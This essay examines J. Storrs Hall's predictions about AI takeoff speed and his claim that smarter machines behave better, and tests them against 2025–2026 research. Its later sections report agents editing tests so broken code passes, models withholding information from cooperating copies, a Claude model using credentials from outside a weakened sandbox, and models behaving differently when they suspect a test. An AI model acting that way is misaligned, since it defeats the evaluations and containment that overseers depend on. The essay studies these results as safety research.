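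Hall suspected that Minsky was closer to the truth than most of the field believed. He still expected any adaptable mind to need a computationally intensive search through possibilities, which he thought would slow down any AI capable of a runaway loop. Much of his case rests on this guess.

Hall concluded that "a full decade" would most likely pass between the first general, autogenous AIs and AIs significantly more capable than humans, and that no single person, group or school of thought would control what happened in that time. Chapter 20 contains no calculation of the ten-year figure.

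### Can a machine improve itself without limit?

The journal paper instead approaches the takeoff through what many AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the belief that a machine could go on improving itself forever. Every learning program up to then had improved for a while and then stalled. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, illustrates the problem with a program that makes other programs faster. Applied to itself, it might become 20 percent more efficient the first time and 3 percent the second, and after a few more rounds there would be nothing left to gain.

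Hall used the word "universality" for the ability to improve without limit, and asked whether any mind could have it. Sceptics, he wrote, argue that animals learn, but chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. They add that people learn a great deal in childhood and then settle down, and that no one has ever improved themselves exponentially.

A more theoretical objection is that every learner needs a bias, a set of built-in assumptions about what to look for. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but narrower. A program that assumes every relationship is a straight line needs only two points to learn one, but it will never learn a curve.

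On the other side, Hall pointed out that evolution faces the same difficulty as a learning program but did not stop at single-celled life. He also compared humans with Neanderthals, who had brains about 10 percent larger than ours but used nearly the same technology for 100,000 years. He thought such a large difference in results had to come from a difference in kind, and that a general ability to learn would explain it.

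The argument he found most convincing was about science. An individual scientist forgets things, gets set in his ways and dies. The scientific community has none of these limits, and there seems to be no upper bound on what it can learn. It can also overcome bias, because scientists start with different assumptions, some of which will suit the problem. Geology eventually accepted continental drift, even though geologists rejected it when Alfred Wegener proposed it.

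If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and organise them like the scientific community. Unlimited improvement therefore does not require a mysterious new kind of mind.

Hall added that the machines would have to be good enough to do research. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, so the average human mind might fall just below universality. He said this estimate agreed with the roughly 1 percent of people who become scientists or engineers, although the top 1 percent begins at about 135 on the usual scale. He also noted that IQ tests do not measure innovation. He wondered whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off.

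Hall concluded that unlimited feedback requires AIs as good as research scientists and a whole community of them, so any takeoff will be slower than people feared. He sets a lower requirement than an objection Yampolskiy reports, a kind of Catch-22 in which a machine would need hyperhuman ability to start the process at all.

The paper also contains a better answer to Tyler than the remark about adding one scientist. If a community succeeds because its members have different biases, a thousand copies of one AI are worth less than a thousand different scientists, because the copies will tend to make the same mistakes. It is hard to say how much less, since developers could give the copies different training or instructions, and even identical researchers can run different experiments.

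Hall ended the paper with the consolation that, if human intelligence is universal, people can understand anything the machines discover, given enough time. But a hyperhuman AI would do in a year what would take one very bright person a million years, so in practice people would have to take most of its discoveries on trust.

### The shortcut Hall feared in 2006

Hall had sounded much more alarmed a year before the book. Kurzweil had proposed that engineers pattern machine intelligence after the human brain so that it would have human values built in. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), a reply in *The Futurist*, Hall agreed that this would be the prudent course, but wrote that it seemed "all too likely that a shortcut exists without that kind of safeguard". Corporations already relied on data-mining systems whose methods no manager understood. Hall thought it was a very short step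 from there to a system that made more profitable decisions for the company than its managers did.

Hall also told Kurzweil that his dates were too conservative. He expected artificial intelligence well before anybody could scan a brain neuron by neuron, a capability Kurzweil predicted for the 2020s. By most estimates, Hall wrote, the necessary hardware was "here now, though it's still pricey". He thought programs could be learning for themselves within ten years, as he also said in his lecture that December.

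In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, published that March, he called runaway AI quite possibly the first of the big problems that new technology would bring. He listed a million dollars as buying 1 teraop of computing in 2000 and 1,000 in 2010. On that trend it would have bought about 128 teraops in 2007, nearly thirteen times what he thought a mature AI might need. In the book, however, he wrote that a single ordinary mind would need one of the world's ten best supercomputers in 2007. Software efficiency explains some of the difference, because his low estimate from 2006 was for sophisticated algorithms and the book's argument is about early, clumsy ones.

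Hall gave "several reasons for a lack of alarm" in the self-improvement paper, which the journal received in October 2006 and accepted in May 2007. The facts had hardly changed since March. The program was missing in both years, but Hall first stressed that somebody might find it soon and later stressed how long it would take to make it work.

Hall still worried about motives. A corporate AI could take ten years to overtake its managers and still have no conscience. In chapter 20 of the book, he wrote that somebody would almost certainly build a superhuman psychopath, probably within two decades. But he rejected the idea that it would appear virtually overnight and take over the world.

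### Does a thousandfold gain take ten years?

In his journal paper, Hall forecast that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on a machine of the same price would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could take a college course in ten minutes, write a book in two or three hours, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

These figures are about right. Ten minutes at that speed is equivalent to 167 hours of study, and a forty-year career would take 15 days. He also said it could read an average book in one second, which is too fast. Someone who normally needs five hours to read a book would need 18 seconds at that speed.

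The ten-year figure is more doubtful. A thousandfold gain in a decade requires computers to double in power for the same price every year. In his 2000 essay, Hall gave the yearly factor as 1.5 and said that computers had improved about a billionfold between 1950 and 2000. Fifty years at 1.5 gives a gain of about 640 million, which is close to his figure, while fifty years of doubling would give about a million billion. At 1.5 a year, computers become only about 58 times as powerful in ten years, and a thousandfold gain takes about 17 years.

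But in chapter 20, Hall wrote that better algorithms had produced speedups roughly similar to those from hardware. He used this to argue that early AI software would be slow. The same observation implies that the software would then speed up quickly, because gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. If each is 1.5-fold a year, the combined gain is 2.25-fold a year.

The effect on the timetable is large. The last column below gives the time for a millionfold gain, which is the distance from one very bright person to a hyperhuman AI:

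| Yearly gain | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (hardware, Hall's rate in 2000) | 17 | 34 |
| 2 (hardware, his rate in 2006 and 2007) | 10 | 20 |
| 2.25 (1.5 each from hardware and software) | 8.5 | 17 |
| 4 (2 each from hardware and software) | 5 | 10 |
| 13 (recent fall in the price of a fixed test score) | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The figure in the bottom row comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. On average, the price fell 13-fold a year. Roodman and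 Bye call this six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. That implies the price of computing falls about 1.5-fold a year, the rate Hall used in 2000.

A model can become a thousand times cheaper without becoming a thousand times faster. Its makers may have found a smaller model that does equally well, or competitors may have forced them to cut the price, and in either case it may answer no faster than before. The same money then buys a thousand minds at the old speed rather than one very fast mind. A thousand minds can do a thousand separate jobs at once, but if a tenth of a project has to be done one step at a time, they will finish it only about ten times as fast as one would.

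Cost is arguably the better measure for the epihuman stage, because Hall defined that stage by comparison with a thousand people. Speed is the relevant measure for writing a book in an afternoon. Neither measures how soon AI will be able to do something it can't do yet, because the test score stays fixed while the price falls.

The rate also varies a lot. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, including yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. Even at 3.2-fold a year, a thousandfold fall takes about six years, so at any of these rates the cost of running many copies drops faster than Hall's decade allows.

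Hall's point that nobody would spare supercomputers for AI has held up less well. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). Chips are still scarce, but people now buy them for AI. This spending is the rush of money that Hall expected after a breakthrough.

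### Secretaries and truck drivers, or programmers?

Hall's prediction about the first jobs of human-level AI went wrong. Programming turned out to be one of the first skilled jobs that AI could do well. One way to measure the progress is by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks a model can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these figures:

| Model | Length of task for a human programmer |
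|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

The last is 1,440 times the first, after a little more than three years. The newer model is far more capable than an AI that can type letters but can't program, though the ratio doesn't mean it is 1,440 times as intelligent as the older one. Progress has also sped up on measures other than coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, mostly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

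A footnote in Hall's journal paper helps explain his mistake. The computer scientist Lou Steinberg had told him why automatic programming had stalled. If the customer's description of a program is much simpler than the program itself, a machine needs general knowledge of the world to understand what the customer wants. Hall took this as a reason to expect slow progress. But language models learned a great deal of general knowledge from text that also included huge amounts of code. A machine can also run code to see whether it works and return to a saved version if it doesn't, which isn't possible after a serious mistake in driving a truck.

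Hall could fairly reply that he was talking about human-level AI, and that a model which programs well may still be hypohuman at other things. Tyler had a good response, which was that there is no such thing as human-level intelligence because machines overtake people in one field at a time. The timing of a takeoff depends mainly on when machines overtake people at AI research, and programming is a large part of that research. If machines had been able to drive trucks long before they could program, people would have had the slow start Hall expected.

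Programming is not the whole of research, though, and companies still employ human programmers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter since then, but three months later they changed them drastically.

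### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

The reason for the change was a study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks looking at data on released and unreleased models, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

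Hall said there would be no "really perceptible acceleration" of this kind until AIs began to rival the whole human AI community. If METR is right, the acceleration came sooner, at a company that still needs its human researchers.

Hall imagined an AI joining the field as one extra colleague, but in practice AI arrived as a tool that all the existing researchers use at once. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the typical participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, presumably because some of the extra work was not worth much. METR gave reasons to suspect that even the lower figures were too high. Still, if each of 1,000 researchers did 1.3 times as much useful work, the gain would be equivalent to 300 new colleagues, even if AI could not replace any of the researchers.

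The evidence for the doubling is weaker than one would like. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks.

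Still, the company's own statements support the same conclusion. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in an investor filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. Cotra (2026) thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

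Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. At that rate, a year's progress takes about seven months. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so faster workers soon have to wait for results.

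All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They arrived at dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 using several simple extrapolations, which are not very independent, and they warn that they wrote quickly and may have made errors. Their forecast moved this far in three months, mostly because of one heavily redacted report, so it could move again.

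Whether any of this refutes Hall's decade depends on when the decade began. Tyler raised this difficulty about takeoffs in general: if the first self-improving system is a company like Google, did the takeoff begin when people founded it? Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the decade would end in 2032, and the forecasters think AI may well pass us four or five years before that. But ChatGPT did not extend its own abilities in the way Hall meant by "autogenous". If the decade starts only when AI can do research without people, it has not started yet and would run into the late 2030s.

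That later date is hard to believe if the acceleration continues. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take five years at a steady double pace. It would take two and a half if the pace were twice the old one in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third. Nobody knows whether the pace will keep doubling. Experiments take time, chips are scarce, and the easiest improvements may run out, as they do for the program that speeds itself up. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

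So far the rise has taken years, as Hall said it would, and no AI has gone from human to godlike ability over a weekend. But two and a half years gives people much less time than a decade would to notice that an AI has the wrong motives and do something about it.

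## 2007: the argument that smarter machines will be better

In chapter 20 of *Beyond AI*, Hall argued that machines would tend to behave better as they became more intelligent. This gave him a reason to be less afraid of a rapid rise in machine intelligence. If he was right, people who ran out of time to correct an AI's motives might still end up with a good AI, because its motives would improve somewhat as its understanding grew.

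He gave ten short arguments under the heading "The Good News". Some are about intelligence itself. Others, such as the point that an AI need not feel sexual jealousy, are about what designers could leave out, and would apply equally to a stupid machine.

### Did people become better because they became smarter?

According to Hall, people forty thousand years ago lived in tribes of a few hundred and were at war almost constantly. Human genes have barely changed since then, but people now live mostly at peace in societies that span continents. Hall inferred that our ideas had improved, and claimed that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter".

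Hall thought ethics and science were nearly the same, since both are collections of wisdom that many people have built up over generations. A science of ethics would combine evolutionary theory, game theory, economics and cognitive science. An AI could read all of this, along with all of moral philosophy, and understand it better than we do.

The argument uses "smarter" in an unusual sense. If our genes are the same, a baby born 40,000 years ago could presumably have grown up to be an engineer. Humanity has accumulated knowledge since then without individual minds becoming more powerful. So the history is evidence that societies behave better as they learn more, but it is little guide to what happens when a single mind becomes far more powerful.

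Knowledge helps a society do whatever it is trying to do, so even the evidence that knowledge makes societies morally better is mixed. Germany was one of the most scientifically advanced countries when its government murdered six million Jews. Hall acknowledged that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century had severely damaged the idea of general progress.

The sciences on Hall's list have the same limitation. They can show whether longer prison sentences reduce theft, but not how much a thief's suffering matters. In the terms of his 2006 lecture, they improve the world model but do not change the utility function.

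Hall's view of moral rules had also shifted. In 2000 he had warned that people who replace inherited rules with their own reasoning throw away wisdom they don't know they have. In 2007 he expected AIs to need the part of a conscience that overrides common sense less, because with wider experience they would foresee the distant consequences that the rules had accounted for.

This argument works only in part, because understanding removes ignorance but not selfishness. The village's rule about empty fields made up for the farmers' ignorance and also restrained their selfishness. A machine that understands soil would know without the rule that land must rest, but a selfish one would still plant its strip.

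### Crime, intelligence and the wealth of nations

Hall's evidence about individuals was that crime falls as IQ rises. He wrote that almost all career criminals are poor and of below-average intelligence. His explanation was that lying, cheating and stealing benefit people only in the very short term, and that smarter people are more likely to realise this.

In his review of the book, Peter McCluskey answered that this is reassuring only if just the number of criminals matters. One fairly clever wrongdoer can do enormous harm, and he gave Mao as an example. If 50 of every 1,000 dull people stole $10,000 each, and two of every 1,000 clever people stole $10 million each, the clever group would have a twenty-fifth as many thieves but do 40 times as much damage.

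The correlation has other explanations. Clever people can usually earn more by honest work, so crime tempts them less. That would hold for an AI only as long as honest work paid it better than theft. Clever criminals are also harder to catch, so they may be missing from the figures.

For whole countries, Hall used World Bank estimates from 2006 of wealth per person:

| Countries | Natural resources | Produced capital, such as factories and roads | Skills and institutions | Total |
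|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | $1,925 | $1,174 | $4,434 | $7,532 |
| Middle income | $3,496 | $5,347 | $18,773 | $27,616 |
| High income | $9,531 | $76,193 | $353,339 | $439,063 |

Natural resources make up 26 percent of the wealth of poor countries but only 2 percent of the wealth of rich ones. In rich countries, 80 percent of wealth is split about equally between skills and institutions such as the rule of law. Hall concluded that honest societies prosper.

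This is a good argument against conquest, at least among humans. An army that seized a rich country's farms and mines would get a fiftieth of the country's wealth and would probably ruin much of the rest. The calculation is different for a superhuman AI, because it would have little use for the people's skills but a lot of use for their land.

The table also describes societies, not their individual members. A country is richer when most of its people are honest, but a thief does better in a rich country than in a poor one because there is more to steal. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and greater intelligence doesn't remove it.

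### What designers could leave out, or put in

Hall wrote that human babies are born to lie, cheat and steal. A child might grow up in a peaceful town or a war, so children evolved to be ready for the worst and to grow out of this behaviour if they live somewhere civilised. Designers could reverse this with AIs, building machines that start out nice and learn selfishness and revenge only if they have to.

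That is sensible advice, but whether an AI starts out nice depends on its designer, not its intelligence. Hall expected corporations to build aggressive and selfish AIs, and armies to build AIs with equally disturbing motives.

He also expected AIs to inherit experience. People pass on what they have learned only through language and example, but programs can copy it directly, much as bacteria exchange small rings of DNA. A new AI could in effect remember things that happened to thousands of others before it existed. If morality is a summary of lessons our ancestors learned from hard experience, such an AI would have those lessons firsthand.

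It would also have first-hand memories of every time another AI got away with cheating. And today's models don't reliably draw moral lessons from a longer record. *The Memory Curse* reports results for Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, without step-by-step reasoning. In one game it cooperated practically all the time, however many past rounds it was shown. In another it cooperated 99 percent of the time when shown three past rounds, never when shown five, and 67 percent of the time when shown eighty, with huge differences between runs, which looks more like instability than learning from experience.

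Hall argued that an AI's indefinite lifetime gives it a better reason to behave than humans have: "Forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed." If a crime has a 1 percent chance of being discovered each year, a person with 40 years to live has about a one in three chance of being caught. Over 500 years, the chance is above 99 percent. But discovery deters a machine only if someone can still punish it, and after 500 years it may be too powerful to punish.

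Hall's most interesting suggestion was that designers could leave out of AIs the feelings about rank that make people obey. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that ordinary people would give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Hall traced this to the pecking order. When food ran short, equal shares might have starved everyone, so the group did better if its high-status members ate and the others gave way without a fight. That required strong feelings about rank, and the same feelings let leaders make people do things that would otherwise horrify them. Hall thought AIs could do without them because markets now share out resources better than rank does.

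So far developers have done nearly the opposite, because they train models to follow instructions. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents went along with requests to be dishonest 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for human agents.

Removing this deference would also have a drawback. A machine that refuses to torture someone because its own judgment forbids it may also refuse to let its makers switch it off or change its goals. That hardly matters if its judgment is good, but if it isn't, its makers can no longer correct it.

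### Widgets and doohickeys

Comparative advantage is the reason a highly productive person can gain by trading with a less productive one, even when the first is better at everything. In Hall's example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. You each work eight hours.

You make 64 widgets, Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you give him 12 widgets for all eight. You finish with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys. You would have needed six and a half hours to make those widgets and two to make the doohickeys yourself, so trading with Joe saved you half an hour. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him 12 hours to make, so he saved four hours.

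The trade works because you could make two widgets in the time you take to make a doohickey, while Joe could make only one in the time he takes. Any price between one and two widgets per doohickey benefits both of you. That range stays the same even if you become a hundred times faster at both jobs. Hall concluded that AIs would always benefit from trading with us, however productive they became.

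The arithmetic is right, but it only compares trading with not trading, and doesn't show that Joe can live on what he earns. Suppose he pays five of his 12 widgets in rent and needs the other seven for food. If a machine on Joe's plot could earn 100 widgets a day, the landlord could charge nearly 100 in rent. Joe would then have nowhere to live, even though he would still gain four hours a day by trading with you. Horses could still pull carts after farmers bought tractors, but farmers stopped keeping them once their work no longer paid for their hay.

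The example also assumes that you won't rob Joe. You trade 12 widgets for his eight doohickeys, and those widgets take you an hour and a half to make. If you could take the doohickeys by force in ten minutes, you would save an hour and fifty minutes instead of half an hour. Hall could reply that Joe will stop making doohickeys if you rob him, and that four days of honest trade would save you more time than a single robbery. That is a good reason not to steal Joe's doohickeys, but a much weaker reason not to take his land, which would go on earning 100 widgets a day without him.

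People mostly leave each other's land alone because laws, police and neighbours stop them from taking it, and because many of them think taking it is wrong. Comparative advantage gives parties who already respect each other's property another reason for peace.

### Can reason tell a machine what to want?

In the argument so far, intelligence helps an agent see what serves its goals. Intelligence might also improve the goals themselves, a bolder idea that philosophers have disagreed about for more than two centuries.

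David Hume held that reason can tell you how to get what you want but not what to want, so a perfectly rational being could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that some aims are themselves irrational and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. For example, Kant would find a contradiction in a thief who hopes to keep what he has stolen, because the thief relies on other people to respect property after refusing to do so himself. A follower of Hume would call the thief selfish but consistent, since he wants everyone except himself to obey the rule.

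The Australian philosopher David Chalmers applied the two views to the intelligence explosion in 2010. If Kant was right and greater intelligence brings greater rationality, he reasoned, an intelligence explosion should also produce a morality explosion. A mistake in the first machine's motives would then matter much less, because its successors would correct it through reasoning.

Chalmers saw that a machine able to reject bad values as irrational could also reject the values its makers carefully gave it. He also doubted that Kant's "rationality" was the same thing as intelligence. Kant's concept may have morality built into it, in which case a machine could be brilliant at science and planning without being rational in his sense. Chalmers leaned toward Hume but was not certain, and he noted that some AIs might have goals that are not neatly separate from their reasoning.

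Hall can't easily appeal to Kant. He had criticised Kant's test in 2000, and his own model of the mind separates the world model from the utility function, which gives it the same structure as Hume's view. He therefore has to argue that clever agents will find good conduct useful.

Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, summarises a talk in which Joshua Fox named this kind of goodness. Fox called benevolence "instrumental" when an agent is kind because others can watch, reward and punish it, and "axiomatic" when kindness is among its basic goals. He argued that superintelligence guarantees neither, since we may be unable to watch or punish a superintelligence.

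Mark Waser, an AI researcher, had taken the opposite side in 2008. According to Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he held that friendly AI is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. Waser argued that any mind with enough foresight will realise it can ignore other people's interests only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". This is Hall's argument from long-term self-interest, with almost none of Hall's qualifications.

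Waser also called ethics an attractor, meaning a state that a system tends to move toward from nearby starting points. Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, accepted this for societies whose members have roughly equal abilities. Where one group is far more capable, he expected members of each group to treat one another ethically, but the stronger group to exploit the weaker. He added that ethics need not be the only attractor; a society of cheaters may settle into a different one.

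Waser replied in the comments with the case of slavery, which he said had ended because free cooperation was more profitable in the long run, not because slaves revolted. Goertzel answered that slaves had never really been less capable than their owners, whatever the owners believed. That seems right, and it makes the case much less comforting. Freeing people is profitable when they can do more as free workers than as slaves, but a machine would not profit from freeing people whose work it doesn't need.

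In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014), Waser partly changed his position. He still held that a diverse society outperforms any single huge mind, so sociability wins eventually, even if no one can threaten the machine. But he admitted that an AI with badly designed motives "could easily be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem". He now thought that a moral sense, not rationality, restrains people, and he wanted machines to have moral emotions that they could not edit. This is close to what Hall had proposed in 2000.

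### Do models that reason more cooperate more?

Language models can be used as a rough test of Hall's claim that smarter agents are more likely to see the value of honesty. If he was right, reasoning models should cooperate more than models that answer immediately.

Li and Shirado (2025) found the reverse in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using the Prisoner's Dilemma and a four-player public goods game. In the latter, each player can keep their points or put them into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among all players. If each has 100 points and all contribute, each ends up with 200. If one player holds back and the other three contribute, that player gets 250 and the others get 150. If nobody contributes, everyone is left with 100.

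These are the numbers of times, out of 100 single-round games, that each model cooperated:

| Company and models | Prisoner's Dilemma: without reasoning | With reasoning | Public goods: without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

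Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps. With fifteen steps, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96 percent to 33 percent. This is a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. But GPT-4o wrote the list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty "and ensure self-interest", so the steps may have pushed it toward selfishness as well as making it think.

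Hall was talking about the long run, and a clever selfish player would cheat in a single round. The researchers also had groups of four play ten rounds, which is a fairer test of his claim. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned. The researchers did not tell the models how many rounds there would be, only that future interactions were uncertain. That should have been enough to make a far-sighted player cautious about cheating, but groups of o1 still cooperated only about a fifth of the time.

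*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar result in public goods games where players could join an institution that punishes those who don't contribute. Older kinds of model hardly ever free-rode, while reasoning models did so considerably more often and earned less.

The pattern was less simple with the models of 2026. In Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, the recent models cheated whether or not they reasoned first. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had older and newer models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. They also added a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The newer reasoning models almost always cooperated in this game but the older ones did not, which suggests that the older models had been reacting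 to how the game looked rather than to its payoffs.

So reasoning helps a model identify when cooperation benefits it, which is part of what Hall claimed. But models differ in how they act on this. In the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, when nobody can retaliate any more, some of the new models kept cooperating and others cheated every time.

### Is it ability or training?

The table of single-round games suggests that which company made a model matters at least as much as whether it reasons. Claude with reasoning cooperated far more often than DeepSeek's V3 without it. Affonso tested this more widely, with 25 models from seven companies and 38 games. The models were similar in coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the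 model's size, generation or ability to reason.

The extremes exaggerate the difference, because the leading models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the cheaper ones also played against each other. Among leading models that faced the same opponents, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56 percent and GPT-5.4 48 percent. Affonso ran each combination of leading model, game and opponent only once, so these numbers are also rough.

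Changes over time support the same conclusion. Cooperation fell from 50 percent to 1.5 percent across successive small OpenAI models, while over a similar period it rose from 8 percent to 57 percent in Google's Flash models. Both companies' models were becoming more able, so ability alone can't explain the opposite trends.

Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth and last round, while Gemini 3 Pro dropped from above 54 percent in the ninth round to zero. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, which would be Fox's axiomatic benevolence, but allows that they may not have worked out that the last round is different. Gemini 3 Pro behaved as Hall's far-sighted but selfish AI would if it knew when the game would end. An AI that expects to live forever has no last round, but it might reach a point where it no longer needs its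 partners, which would give it the same reason to stop cooperating.

Selfishness can't explain every failure, because some models don't cooperate even when they would lose nothing by it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model into a simulated organisation and told them all to maximise its total revenue. Each copy held information that others needed for their tasks, and lost nothing by sending it. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible result, the weaker o3-mini 50 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 percent. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with success, although eight models are too few to rule out a correlation.

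To find out whether the models were unwilling or unable to cooperate, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95 percent of the best result, so it could ask for information and complete its tasks. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15 percent. Yadav and colleagues concluded that o3 was withholding information, and the private reasoning of weak performers included explicit decisions to withhold it.

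The result for o3-mini fits this less well. In the ordinary version, it answered 95 percent of requests, but its group's result fell from 50 percent to 17 percent when the program made the requests. Perhaps o3-mini readily answered requests but handled large numbers of messages badly. The remedies were simple. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the results of those that had trouble carrying out the work.

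Tests of cheating show equally large differences. An agent cheats on a task if, for example, it edits a test so that a broken program will pass. The security company Gray Swan (December 2026), in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
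| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google sells its Flash models as a faster and cheaper line, and 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. This is consistent with Hall's argument, but comparing finished products can't show whether greater intelligence caused the difference. The two models also had different training, and a company may put more safety work into its best model.

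Successive versions of one model come a little closer. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent.

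Mythos 5.2 was also better at finding bugs, so ability and good conduct rose together, as Hall predicted. But a modest gain in ability is unlikely to have cut the misconduct to a twelfth, and a change in training is the more likely cause. The experiment with OpenAI's o3 supports this, since further training for ability alone made that model more likely to break a promise when its grader rewarded finished tasks.

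### Eyes on the coffee machine

All these figures come from tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

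A low measured rate of misconduct could then be a poor guide to how a model behaves in real use. For example, a model might break out of its sandbox in 1.5 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 40 percent when it doesn't. If it is suspicious 96 percent of the time during testing, researchers will measure a rate of about 3 percent. In real use, where it has less reason for suspicion, the rate could be more than ten times as high.

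Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like this. A model can wonder whether it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. Researchers can look for a difference in behavior by comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. If it mentions one in nearly every run, they have few others to compare, and a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. The problem is worse with more capable models because they are better at spotting the signs of a test.

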